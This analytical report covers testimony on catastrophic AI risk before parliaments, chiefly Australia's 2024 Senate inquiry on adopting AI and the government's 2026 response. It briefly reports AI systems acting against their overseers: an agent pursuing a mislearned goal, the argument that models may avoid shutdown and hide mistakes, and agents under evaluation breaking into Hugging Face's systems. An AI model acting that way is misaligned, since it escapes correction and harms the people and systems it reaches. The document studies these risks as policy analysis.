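# Testimony on catastrophic AI risk in parliaments outside the United States and United Kingdom, 2023 to 2025

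## What lawmakers were told and how their response can be judged

Between 2023 and 2025, scientists, campaigners and technology companies gave evidence to parliaments about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some warned of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. A few went further and warned of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, the subject came before lawmakers in Canberra, Ottawa, Brussels, Seoul, Tokyo, Brasília and several smaller capitals. Their procedures differ a good deal, which affects how far a warning can get in each parliament.

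### How evidence reaches a parliament

Parliaments do most of their detailed work in committees. Committees either improve bills or study issues, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Guide for Witnesses Appearing before House of Commons Committees*. In an inquiry, which Canadians call a study, members look into a broad question and finish with a report. When they scrutinise a bill, they go through the clauses of a draft law and propose amendments.

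Inquiries usually receive evidence in writing first. The Australian Senate says that anyone may write to one of its committees, and that the committee normally picks its oral witnesses from the people who wrote. The House of Commons of Canada tells prospective witnesses that any person or organisation can file a brief without appearing. It is therefore easy to put a warning about human extinction before a committee, but members may not read it.

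Terms of reference, the instructions that set up an inquiry, also shape what members hear. When the Australian Senate created its AI committee in March 2024, it asked for evidence on "risks and harms" and gave bias, discrimination and error as its examples. None of the seven headings in the terms mentions catastrophe. A witness who wanted to discuss AI escaping human control had to raise it under a heading that senators had drafted with other subjects in mind.

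After the hearings, the members debate a draft, adopt a report and present it to their chamber. According to the House of Commons of Canada, a Canadian committee's report may include dissenting opinions and request a government response. The government then has 120 days to answer a House committee and 150 days to answer a Senate one, under the Privy Council Office's *Guidelines for preparing government responses to parliamentary committee reports* (2023). Governments do not always meet such deadlines. The Australian Senate resolved in 1973 that governments should respond within three months, but five years later one of its committees could find only one response that had complied. The government later agreed to six months. In *Government Is Ignoring Parliament's Best Work* (2026), Kate Chaney, a member of Australia's lower house, complained that the government had left more than 50 House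 committee inquiries unanswered since 2022. Chaney was arguing against the government of the day, and her count excludes Senate inquiries, but it gives some idea of how often reports go unanswered.

Testimony on a bill has a shorter route to law, because a member can turn a witness's suggestion into an amendment. But a bill about software for hiring or medical diagnosis leaves little room to discuss engineered pandemics, and if the bill lapses at an election, its amendments lapse too. The same testimony may therefore change the law in one country but not in another, for reasons that have little to do with its merit.

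### The documents behind the testimony

Much of what witnesses said had already appeared in a few public texts. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. The letter's less famous proposals are closer to what a legislature can deliver: dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Institute counts some 31,800 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Quebec research institute Mila and later a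 witness in Ottawa (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*).

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed it when Roose (2023) reported it in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement gives no argument, probability, date or proposed measure, so a witness can cite it to show that well-informed people are worried, but for very little else.

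At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It created no legal duties. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with problems of control. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea took part, so a witness in any of those countries could remind members that their own government had already accepted that such models could cause catastrophic harm. A sceptical member could quote the same declaration, since the governments also wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

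The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific review, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, too late for many of the hearings. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and makes no policy recommendations.

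The testimony is not fully independent of these texts. Bengio signed both letters, chaired the review and testified. Good Ancestors Policy and Harmony Intelligence, which both gave evidence in Australia, are listed among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. When witnesses cite the review after contributing to it, the committee has heard only one body of opinion. But the contributors also include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who are well known for doubting the more dramatic forecasts, and the review sets out where experts disagree.

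### What the witnesses warned of

The most concrete warning was that a person, group or state could use an AI model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to attack computer systems. Few people can grow a dangerous pathogen, because much of the know-how comes only from years in a laboratory. The argument is that a model that answers follow-up questions and spots mistakes supplies some of that know-how, so more people can make a serious attempt, and one success is enough to cause a disaster. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model.

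There was more evidence for this argument by 2026 than in 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. There is less direct evidence on weapons. Researchers cannot legally or ethically test whether a model helps novices build them, so they measure how much it helps with harmless stand-in tasks. One such study found that a model helped substantially more than internet access alone, while earlier, smaller studies found little or no added benefit. The difficulty of buying equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out the procedures may still stop most novices.

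Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The argument that this could happen starts with training. Developers reward behaviour rather than writing goals into a model, so the model may learn something other than what they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but a similar failure in a very capable system might not be, since avoiding shutdown and hiding mistakes are useful steps towards almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

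In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, and their evidence of propensity came largely from laboratories. Seven months later the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, examined a real incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had come together outside a laboratory. The two judgements differ less than they seem to, because they define "loss of control" differently. The February definition covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas the panel's covers any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People did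 stop the agents in this incident. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

Some witnesses also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but witnesses define it differently, and an estimate means little without its definition. Because laws take years to write and bring into force, a bill introduced today may come too late if AGI is three years off, while members can wait for better evidence if it is thirty years off.

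The best support for short timelines is the growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. At a 50% success rate, the longest manageable task grew from a few seconds in 2019 to two and a half hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, systems would manage eight-hour tasks about a year later. But the figure depends heavily on the success rate. At 80%, the 2025 systems managed only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Extrapolation is also a weak guide to when the rate of progress will change. The OECD, whose scenarios Bengio and colleagues reproduce, considers a range of outcomes plausible by 2030, from no further progress to systems that match human remote workers.

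### The case against acting on the warnings

Many witnesses and members answered that present harms deserve priority. Fraudsters clone voices, abusers generate sexual images of real people, and flawed software turns down job applicants. Victims of these harms can come to a hearing, and lawmakers can check afterwards whether a law has helped. Parliamentary time and regulators' budgets are limited, so attention to a hypothetical disaster leaves less of both for present harms. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments must address both immediate risks and the threat to human existence. Doing both is easier for a large state than for a committee with one report to write. Some measures, such as incident reporting and independent audits, would serve both purposes.

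Others objected that the danger is speculative. Some experts think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They can also point out that in the best-known laboratory demonstrations, researchers had told the model to pursue its goal "at all costs". A warning that no observation could refute is also a poor basis for law. The usual reply is that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The 2026 incident weakens the claim that nothing of the kind happens outside a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

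The objection that most influenced governments was that regulation slows innovation. Compliance costs are immediate and hardest on small firms, while the benefit is uncertain and spread across the world. Most frontier models come from the United States, so a middle-sized country that regulates alone may lose products and investment without making those models any safer. Restrictions can even weaken security, because defenders use the same tools as attackers to find software flaws. But accidents and misuse also erode public trust and slow adoption, and a country that relies on imported models still bears the consequences when they fail.

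### Five steps of uptake

Uptake is how far a parliament carried a piece of testimony. It runs over five steps, and each has its own criterion.

| Step | Criterion | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | A witness put the claim to members, in a hearing or in writing | A newspaper article or a private meeting |
| Recorded | The committee describes the claim in its report or another official paper | A transcript or a published submission alone |
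| Endorsed | The committee or chamber states in its own name that the risk is real or needs attention | A dissenting opinion or one member's speech |
| Recommended | The committee or chamber asks for a specific measure against the risk | A general call for safe or responsible AI |
| Enacted or funded | A law contains a provision aimed at the risk, or a budget pays for work on it | A ministerial promise |

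A bill that has passed only one of two chambers counts as recommended, as does a recommendation that a government has accepted but not acted on. Countries can also skip steps. For example, a government may fund an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises ministers, even if no committee asked for one.

This scale cannot establish whether testimony caused a measure. By 2024 ministers had signed the Bletchley Declaration, companies had lobbied them, and the EU had written a law that others could copy. A measure that matches a witness's request could have resulted from any of these. Evidence of influence is stronger where a committee cites the witness by name or borrows the wording of a submission, but even then the members may have been seeking support for something they already wanted.

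A higher step also does not mean that a parliament responded more wisely. A committee that studies loss of control closely and rejects the concern for good reasons ranks as "recorded", the same step as a committee that only pasted a paragraph about it into its report. Even a weak statutory duty ranks above a strong recommendation.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, to pick out the largest models. The usual estimate is:

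training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

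Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on that much text would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. This is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶.

Lawmakers like the measure because a company can calculate it from two numbers before anyone tests the model. But it is only a rough proxy for danger. The formula covers the main training run, while recent capability gains have come increasingly from later refinement and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Training also becomes more efficient, perhaps threefold a year, though the plausible range is twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a developer could match the model in the example two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below both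 thresholds.

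## Australia's Senate committee on adopting AI, 2024

The Australian Senate created its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, just after opponents voted down a motion from the Coalition, the conservative alliance then in opposition, for a joint committee of both houses. More than two years later, the government agreed to a joint inquiry, as Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The 2024 committee had six members, and no party had enough votes to adopt a report on its own. The members were two Labor senators from the governing party, including the chair, Tony Sheldon; two Coalition senators; the deputy chair, David Shoebridge of the Greens; and David Pocock, an independent from the Australian Capital Territory.

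The inquiry's terms of reference covered Australia's uptake of AI and the potential benefits and harms, but did not mention catastrophe. According to the final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September. It spent much of its time on elections. An interim report in October dealt only with AI's effects on democracy, and the Senate moved the final deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that members could see whether AI-generated fakes would disrupt the United States election. The members concluded that AI had apparently made no significant difference there.

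The final report was 222 pages long, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). That count includes a dissent from the Coalition members and additional comments from the Greens and from Pocock.

### The hearing on 16 August 2024

The main safety witnesses, Greg Sadler and Soroush Pour, appeared late on a day dominated by technology companies. Regan (2024) previewed the hearing under the headline *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry*. Microsoft's evidence starts about five hours into the recording, and Sadler and Pour follow almost half an hour later.

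Sadler runs Good Ancestors, a charity that develops policies on what it considers this century's most challenging problems, and is the spokesperson for the campaign Australians for AI Safety. Pour is chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a startup that tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. In the campaign's account of the hearing, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), Pour warns that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and that the outcome "could be catastrophic" unless the government does the work needed to prevent it. Sadler argues in his statement that the government will not achieve its economic ambitions for AI unless it satisfies Australians that it is working to make AI safe.

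Neither statement contains a date for AGI. Pour's "next generation" comes closest, and in 2024 it suggested a short wait, since the leading companies were releasing new models every year or so. He gave no probability either, so senators had little to check later.

Both men asked for an AI safety institute. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but Sadler told the senators that its focus on adoption gave it a "competing requirement with safety" (quoted in Pocock, 2024, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*). He wanted a separate body, on the British model, dedicated to thinking about the risks of frontier models. Sadler was making an old argument in regulation, that an agency that must promote an industry has a reason to go easy on it. Governments often separate promotion from regulation for this reason.

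In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, Australia had joined other governments in committing to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, but the industry minister, Ed Husic, had not explained how he would meet that commitment. According to Australians for AI Safety, Pocock was concerned that Husic kept creating temporary expert groups and had taken no steps towards a permanent institute. When Pocock heard what Canada and the United Kingdom spent on their institutes, he replied, "That seems very doable to me."

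Microsoft also supported the proposal. Lee Hickin, who led the company's AI policy work in Asia, told senators that Australian business would benefit if the country joined the international network of institutes, citing learning, skills and a place on the global stage. Pour also made a commercial case, predicting that an institute would help create a powerful new export industry. His own company works in that industry and could expect to gain from public spending on model testing. A senator could therefore support an institute for economic reasons without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

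After a hearing, Australian senators can ask witnesses to answer further questions in writing. The inquiry's *Additional Documents* list includes 59 sets of such answers, five of them from Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence. Sheldon had asked the two organisations about workplace participation. Pocock asked how to regulate deepfakes and how to fund and structure a safety institute. Shoebridge asked how to engage the government on safety policy that cuts across departments, and requested a legal comparison of the Canadian and European AI acts as they might apply in Australia. Going by the titles, nobody asked in writing how a model might help someone build a weapon, how likely a loss of control was, or when it might happen. The senators seem to have valued the two men's advice on institutions and law but done little to examine the forecast behind it.

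### What the submissions added

Good Ancestors went further in its written submission. According to the organisation's summary, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the submission named misuse and loss of control as the main ways AI could become a safety risk. The proposed institute would evaluate advanced systems, drive research into their safety and work with its counterparts abroad.

The submission also proposed safety screening of synthetic DNA. Anyone who tries to build a virus with an AI model's advice still needs physical genetic material, and companies make DNA to order. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and can refuse suspicious customers. Good Ancestors wanted the government to require screening through BICON, the system that sets the conditions for biological imports. This was probably the safety groups'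 most practical idea, because it targets a material that attackers need whichever AI model they use, and it would not have needed an AI law. The committee did not include it in any of its 13 recommendations.

More than 40 Australian experts signed the submission from Australians for AI Safety, which again asked for an institute. "Too often, lessons are learned only after something goes wrong," they wrote. In a statement from Australians for AI Safety (2023), Sadler had complained that the United Nations recognised catastrophic and existential risks from AI while the Australian government would not. The government then signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in January 2024 it promised to support global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". Because the government had now acknowledged the danger, the campaigners could move on to asking what it intended to do about it.

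They also relied on opinion polls. In a University of Queensland survey, 80% of Australians considered AI risk a global priority, and most respondents wanted the government to focus on preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". Such polls show politicians that action would be popular, but they are not evidence that the danger is real, since most respondents know about frontier models only from the news. In its chapter on regulation, the committee cited the Queensland survey for a narrower finding, that mandatory audits before release ranked second among the public's priorities.

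The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, also sent a submission. In the same chapter, the committee cited it only in a footnote, as one of six submissions in favour of an oversight body that could evaluate AI models. Support for testing was broad enough to include Infosys, an Indian information technology company, which sent another of the six.

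The starkest warning came from Hunter Jay, a software engineer who co-founded a company that automates fruit harvesting. In *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, Jay wrote that if current trends continued, AI "could kill literally everybody on earth" before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. He saw no existential risk from existing systems and expected the next generation to be much the same, a tool that governments should regulate as a tool. He thought the danger would come after that.

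Jay and Pour therefore appeared to disagree about the next generation of models. Their statements are compatible if Pour meant something like a serious terrorist attack, which would be a grave risk to public safety but fall far short of extinction. Even so, a senator who read both could have been unsure how soon to worry. Jay's date put the danger within a senator's own career, but it is hard to use as a forecast. He wrote that a disaster *could* happen by 2031 and gave no probability, so he would not be proved wrong if none had happened by then.

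### Witnesses with other priorities

Some witnesses thought Australia was already too worried about AI risk. Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the University of Adelaide's machine learning institute, testified on 16 July. According to the university's *'AI is the technology of our time'* (2024), he told senators that a focus on risk instead of opportunity had made Australia slow to adopt AI and capture its benefits.

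Sadler also wanted the benefits of AI, and the government's 2023 discussion paper agreed that adoption was low, but both differed from van den Hengel about the cause. Van den Hengel blamed too much attention to risk. The discussion paper partly blamed low public trust, in which case visible safety work would speed up adoption. The polls show that many Australians distrust AI, but they don't settle the disagreement, because companies may hold back for other reasons, such as cost or a lack of skilled staff.

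Industry bodies argued against new legislation. The Financial Services Council warned of "red tape", and DIGI, which represents digital companies, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing laws before writing any specific to AI. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, also wanted the government to use existing laws first and then look for gaps, saying that discrimination law already covers decisions people make with new technology. Her argument is persuasive for a biased hiring tool but much less so for a frontier model that might help design a chemical weapon, because laws written for people who make decisions do not obviously oblige a developer to test for that danger before release. In January 2024, the government had concluded that its regulatory framework did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models.

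The Kingston AI Group took a middle position. It pointed out that most of the AI industry is overseas and doubted that Australia could regulate it directly. Instead it proposed an audit body that would hold companies to their claims about their products, much as food inspectors do. This body could check whether a company had described its model honestly, but it would have nothing to check about weapons if the company had made no claim about them.

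Most of the evidence on risk concerned harms that were already happening or imminent. Researchers at the University of New South Wales described a proposal to use AI in deciding who qualifies for disability funding. Many people with disabilities feared that a system built around statistical norms would misjudge them, since their lives often do not fit those norms. The Department of Home Affairs was concerned that hostile states would train AI on stolen personal data, and that large numbers of machine-written letters would mislead politicians about what voters want. The committee had to divide the space in its report between catastrophic risk and these harms, which witnesses could tie to particular people and decisions.

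### How the report treats catastrophic risk

The committee reviewed the dangers of AI near the start of its second chapter. It divided the subject as follows.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, discrimination and error | 2.4 to 2.10 | 7 |
| Transparency | 2.11 to 2.15 | 5 |
| Privacy and data security | 2.16 to 2.29 | 14 |
| High-risk and problematic uses, including deepfakes | 2.30 to 2.35 | 6 |
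| Frontier models and catastrophic risks | 2.36 to 2.39 | 4 |

The number of paragraphs is a crude measure of coverage, but the last four also contain little detail. Paragraph 2.36 defines frontier models. The next two quote or paraphrase the Bletchley Declaration, crediting Good Ancestors for pointing out the relevant words, and 2.39 lists what Good Ancestors believed Australia had committed to by signing it. These paragraphs report that 28 countries were concerned, but not why. The committee did not explain how a model could help an attacker or why a system might come to resist control. It also did not set out the case against these fears, which a sceptical reader would have wanted just as much.

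The committee also used "frontier model" in an unusual sense. Citing a 2022 paper from the Future of Life Institute, it applied the term to general-purpose systems "with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security", rather than to all of the most capable models of the day. Its examples included designing chemical weapons and evading human control. This definition excludes any model that turns out to be harmless, however advanced, and leaves open the disputed question of whether today's leading systems have such capabilities.

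The committee defined AGI in its opening chapter, comparing it to the machines in *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The term does not appear in the chapter on regulation, nor does any estimate of when AGI might arrive.

The committee's report used "existential risks" in a different sense from some of the submissions it received. Its account of the dangers opened with a passage from the Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, which sorted AI risks into technical risks, human rights and societal risks, and what others had called "existential risks". The Law Council traced this last group to "concerns of what it means to be human" and how people understand their dealings with machines, which is existential in the sense of existentialist philosophy. Jay and the Existential Risk Observatory used the phrase to mean the death of everyone. The chapter never gives that meaning, and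 the phrase appears again only in a footnote, as part of the Observatory's name. A senator who read the phrase there could easily have concluded that the submissions warning of existential risk were about human identity.

The committee returned to the subject in a single paragraph of its own views, 2.157. It wrote that frontier models "may possess capabilities that pose severe threats", gave the design of chemical weapons as its example, and called preventing AI's use for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" a key consideration for regulation. The committee was referring to people misusing AI. Its conclusions did not mention the possibility that a system might evade human control, although its definition had.

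Press coverage blurred the difference between what the committee had quoted and what it believed. Muscat (2024) wrote in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* that, according to the inquiry, AI could cause "catastrophic harm", a phrase the committee had quoted from the Bletchley Declaration. AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright 'pirates'* was closer to the report's main concerns.

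### Recommendation 3

Three of the 13 recommendations dealt with AI law in general, three with workers, three with the creative industries and two with automated decisions. The other two concerned Australia's own AI capability and the growth of infrastructure such as data centres. None was specifically about catastrophic risk, but Recommendation 3 came close.

Two months before the report, the government published a proposals paper with ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Developers would have to test their systems before and after release, be open about how they built them, and be accountable for managing the risks. The committee recommended that Parliament put these duties into a new Act covering the whole economy. The Act would define high-risk uses by general principles, with a list of examples. In Recommendation 3, the committee asked the government to put general-purpose models,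 such as the large language models behind chatbots, on that list.

This addressed a weakness in the government's plan. Laws of this type usually classify AI by its use, so a tool that screens job applicants is high-risk and one that recommends films is not. A general-purpose model can do both. Some respondents to an earlier government consultation warned that such a scheme could miss unpredictable risks, especially from frontier models. Pour and Sadler might well have welcomed a rule that covered the models themselves.

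The committee reached that conclusion for different reasons, which it set out in paragraphs 2.175 to 2.177 of *Chapter 2*: the developers' secrecy, their market power, their "aversion to accountability and regulatory compliance", the "overt and explicit theft" of copyrighted work, the scraping of personal information, the breadth and scale of the models' possible applications, and the developers' avoidance of the committee's questions. Of these, only breadth and scale have much bearing on catastrophic risk, and the committee mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control.

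The senators' irritation had built up over months of questioning. They gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Amazon declined to disclose the specific sources of its training data. Meta admitted that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer when senators asked about private messages on WhatsApp. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of global privacy policy, could not tell them whether people posting in 2007 had knowingly agreed to let their posts be used to train a technology that did not yet exist. These exchanges probably influenced Recommendation 3 more than anything the safety witnesses said. The government had also already asked, in its proposals paper, whether its principles should apply to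 general-purpose models.

The reasons behind a rule affect how people later write the details. A legislator worried about copyright would want developers to disclose their training data, while one worried about chemical weapons would want independent experts to test a model for dangerous knowledge before its release, and someone to have the power to delay it. The proposals paper described testing as a way to ensure that systems "perform as intended and meet appropriate performance metrics". A model that gives accurate answers about toxic chemistry may be performing as intended, so such a test would catch the danger only if the metrics covered it.

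Unlike the European and South Korean laws, Recommendation 3 had no compute threshold, so it would have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk. Some developers had objected to the burden, and the committee replied that firms able to afford such models could afford to comply. That is a good answer for a company like Google, but not for a university that builds a small language model for research. The committee's examples of general-purpose systems even included AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the computer game *StarCraft II*. Legislators would have had to narrow the category before drafting the law.

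### Pocock's comments and the Coalition's dissent

The committee acknowledged in paragraph 2.152 that several participants wanted an oversight body "such as an AI safety institute", citing Sadler's testimony, but did not say whether it agreed. Pocock recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. He also supported all the committee's recommendations, but thought that some needed to go "further, faster".

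Pocock, the committee member most sympathetic to frontier safety, described the evidence for a centre as strong, and the only testimony he quoted in support was Sadler's. No other passage in the inquiry's published conclusions follows a safety witness so closely. He had asked Sadler and Pour for advice on funding and structure, but his one-sentence recommendation for a centre specified no budget, staff or powers. It was the only one of his four recommendations on frontier safety. The others called for quick legislation on the guardrails, a ban on AI in electoral material, and stronger copyright law with a public register of works.

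The two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with their colleagues mainly about the remedy. In *Dissenting report*, they wrote that a new AI Act should be a "last resort" because it would hold back private firms when productivity was barely growing. They cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. They wanted Parliament to amend existing laws first and use a new Act only for the remaining gaps. They considered Recommendation 3 unnecessary, arguing that good enough principles for identifying high-risk AI would catch dangerous models without a list. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the principles being good enough. General principles leave developers and regulators to argue over each model, a dispute that a list would settle in advance.

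The dissenting senators called AI's threat to cyber security and privacy "unprecedented" and accused the government of "complete inaction". Their concerns were data theft, scams, breaches of copyright and foreign states that target Australians. They did not discuss biological or chemical weapons or loss of control in their reply to the final report. Their dissent is therefore not a rejection of the safety witnesses' case, but it suggests that the case made little impression on them.

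### Place on the uptake scale

The Senate committee carried some of the safety witnesses' claims much further than others.

| Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People could use frontier models to cause a catastrophe | Endorsed | The committee's own view, 2.157 |
| Frontier models could evade human control | Recorded | The definition in 2.36 |
| Australia needs an AI safety institute | Recorded | 2.152; only Pocock recommended funding one |
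| AI could kill everyone before 2031 | Heard | Jay's letter |

The committee explained in detail why Recommendation 3 put general-purpose models on the list, and catastrophe was not among its reasons, so the inquiry reached "endorsed" for misuse but no higher level. One could still argue that the recommendation was a measure against catastrophic risk, since it asked for stricter regulation of these models about twenty paragraphs after the committee had called the prevention of catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation. If the government had adopted it, the developers of frontier models would have faced new testing duties, whatever the senators' motives. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, and it also decided to create an AI safety institute, which the committee had not recommended.

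## What Australia's government did with the Senate report

When the Senate committee recommended a standalone AI act in November 2024, the government had not yet decided whether it wanted one. Its September 2024 proposals paper had offered three ways to turn the ten mandatory guardrails into law. Parliament could amend existing laws field by field, so that the medical devices regulator, for example, would enforce the guardrails for medical software. It could pass a framework act with common definitions and duties, which existing regulators would apply through their own amended laws. Or it could pass one AI act for the whole economy, the option the committee later recommended.

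The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which belong to no particular field until someone uses them. If Parliament only amended existing laws, developers might release such models before any regulator had a clear duty to check them.

### An institute instead of an act

In August 2025 the government dropped its plan for a permanent AI advisory board, although Pocock had complained a year earlier about the government's reliance on temporary expert groups. Tim Ayres had by then replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. The government had already spent A$188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site.

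On 25 November 2025 Ayres announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, which would open by early 2026, as reported in Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. Australians for AI Safety (2025), which had campaigned for an institute, welcomed the announcement. It called the decision a response to requests dating back to 2023, and warned that the institute's success would depend on its leadership and a clear mission.

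The National AI Plan, released on 2 December, put the ten guardrails on hold, as business had wanted, Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. Under the plan's safety chapter, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, each regulator stays responsible for AI harms in its own field and the institute advises them all. This resembles the first option in the proposals paper, but without the guardrails. Within about a week, the government had accepted the safety witnesses' request for an institute but not the committee's recommendation for an act.

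### The response of 1 April 2026

The government took sixteen months to answer the committee, although the Senate allows three. It grouped the recommendations into seven themes without saying which it accepted. Recommendation 3, on general-purpose models, appears only by number, in a list of those that the part on safety and regulation "addresses". Readers have to infer the answer from the government's general policy that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The government named laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workplaces and discrimination, among others, but none of the laws it named deals mainly with weapons or with how a developer trains a model.

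The institute receives A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. It monitors and tests frontier models, passes what it learns to ministers and regulators, and works with its counterparts abroad. The government said the institute "will not be a regulator", so it cannot order a company to fix a dangerous model or delay its release. Nothing in the response obliges companies to let the institute test their models. Britain allocated around A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, Canada around A$50 million over five years and Singapore around A$11 million a year, according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026).

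The government came closest to addressing catastrophic misuse in one bullet point, which reported that the Department of Home Affairs expects AI to "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks" and perhaps to create unknown ones, and that the department coordinates a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI. Another point mentions the government's general crisis management framework, which would also apply to an AI incident. The response does not mention loss of control, or biological or chemical weapons, although the committee had given chemical weapons as its example of a severe threat. The government wrote less about the danger in 2026 than it had in January 2024, before the inquiry began, when it promised to support action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI".

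The government's response also does not estimate when more capable systems will arrive. The closest it comes to a timeline is a forecast by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The agency had also found that only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation. The government says the agency based this on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years before the response.

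### Two critics and the government's case

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, had served on one of the temporary expert groups. In a speech at the National Press Club, he said the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, including his view that Australia needed dedicated AI legislation. He welcomed the safety institute but said he could not see why ministers would turn down free, private advice from independent experts. He also asked what made Australia so special that it would see the benefits of AI without the new laws other countries were introducing.

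Information Age reported that Walsh's speech argued from present harms: scams, stolen creative work, and chatbots that had allegedly encouraged suicidal users. His example of a harm that needed a new law was the distribution of deepfake nudes, which Parliament had to criminalise. The government cited the same reform in its April response as evidence that it was keeping its laws up to date. Both readings are fair, because Parliament closed the gap by amending one statute, without an AI act, but did so after people had been harmed. Legislating after the fact may be tolerable for harms that a country can correct as it goes along, but it is a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic.

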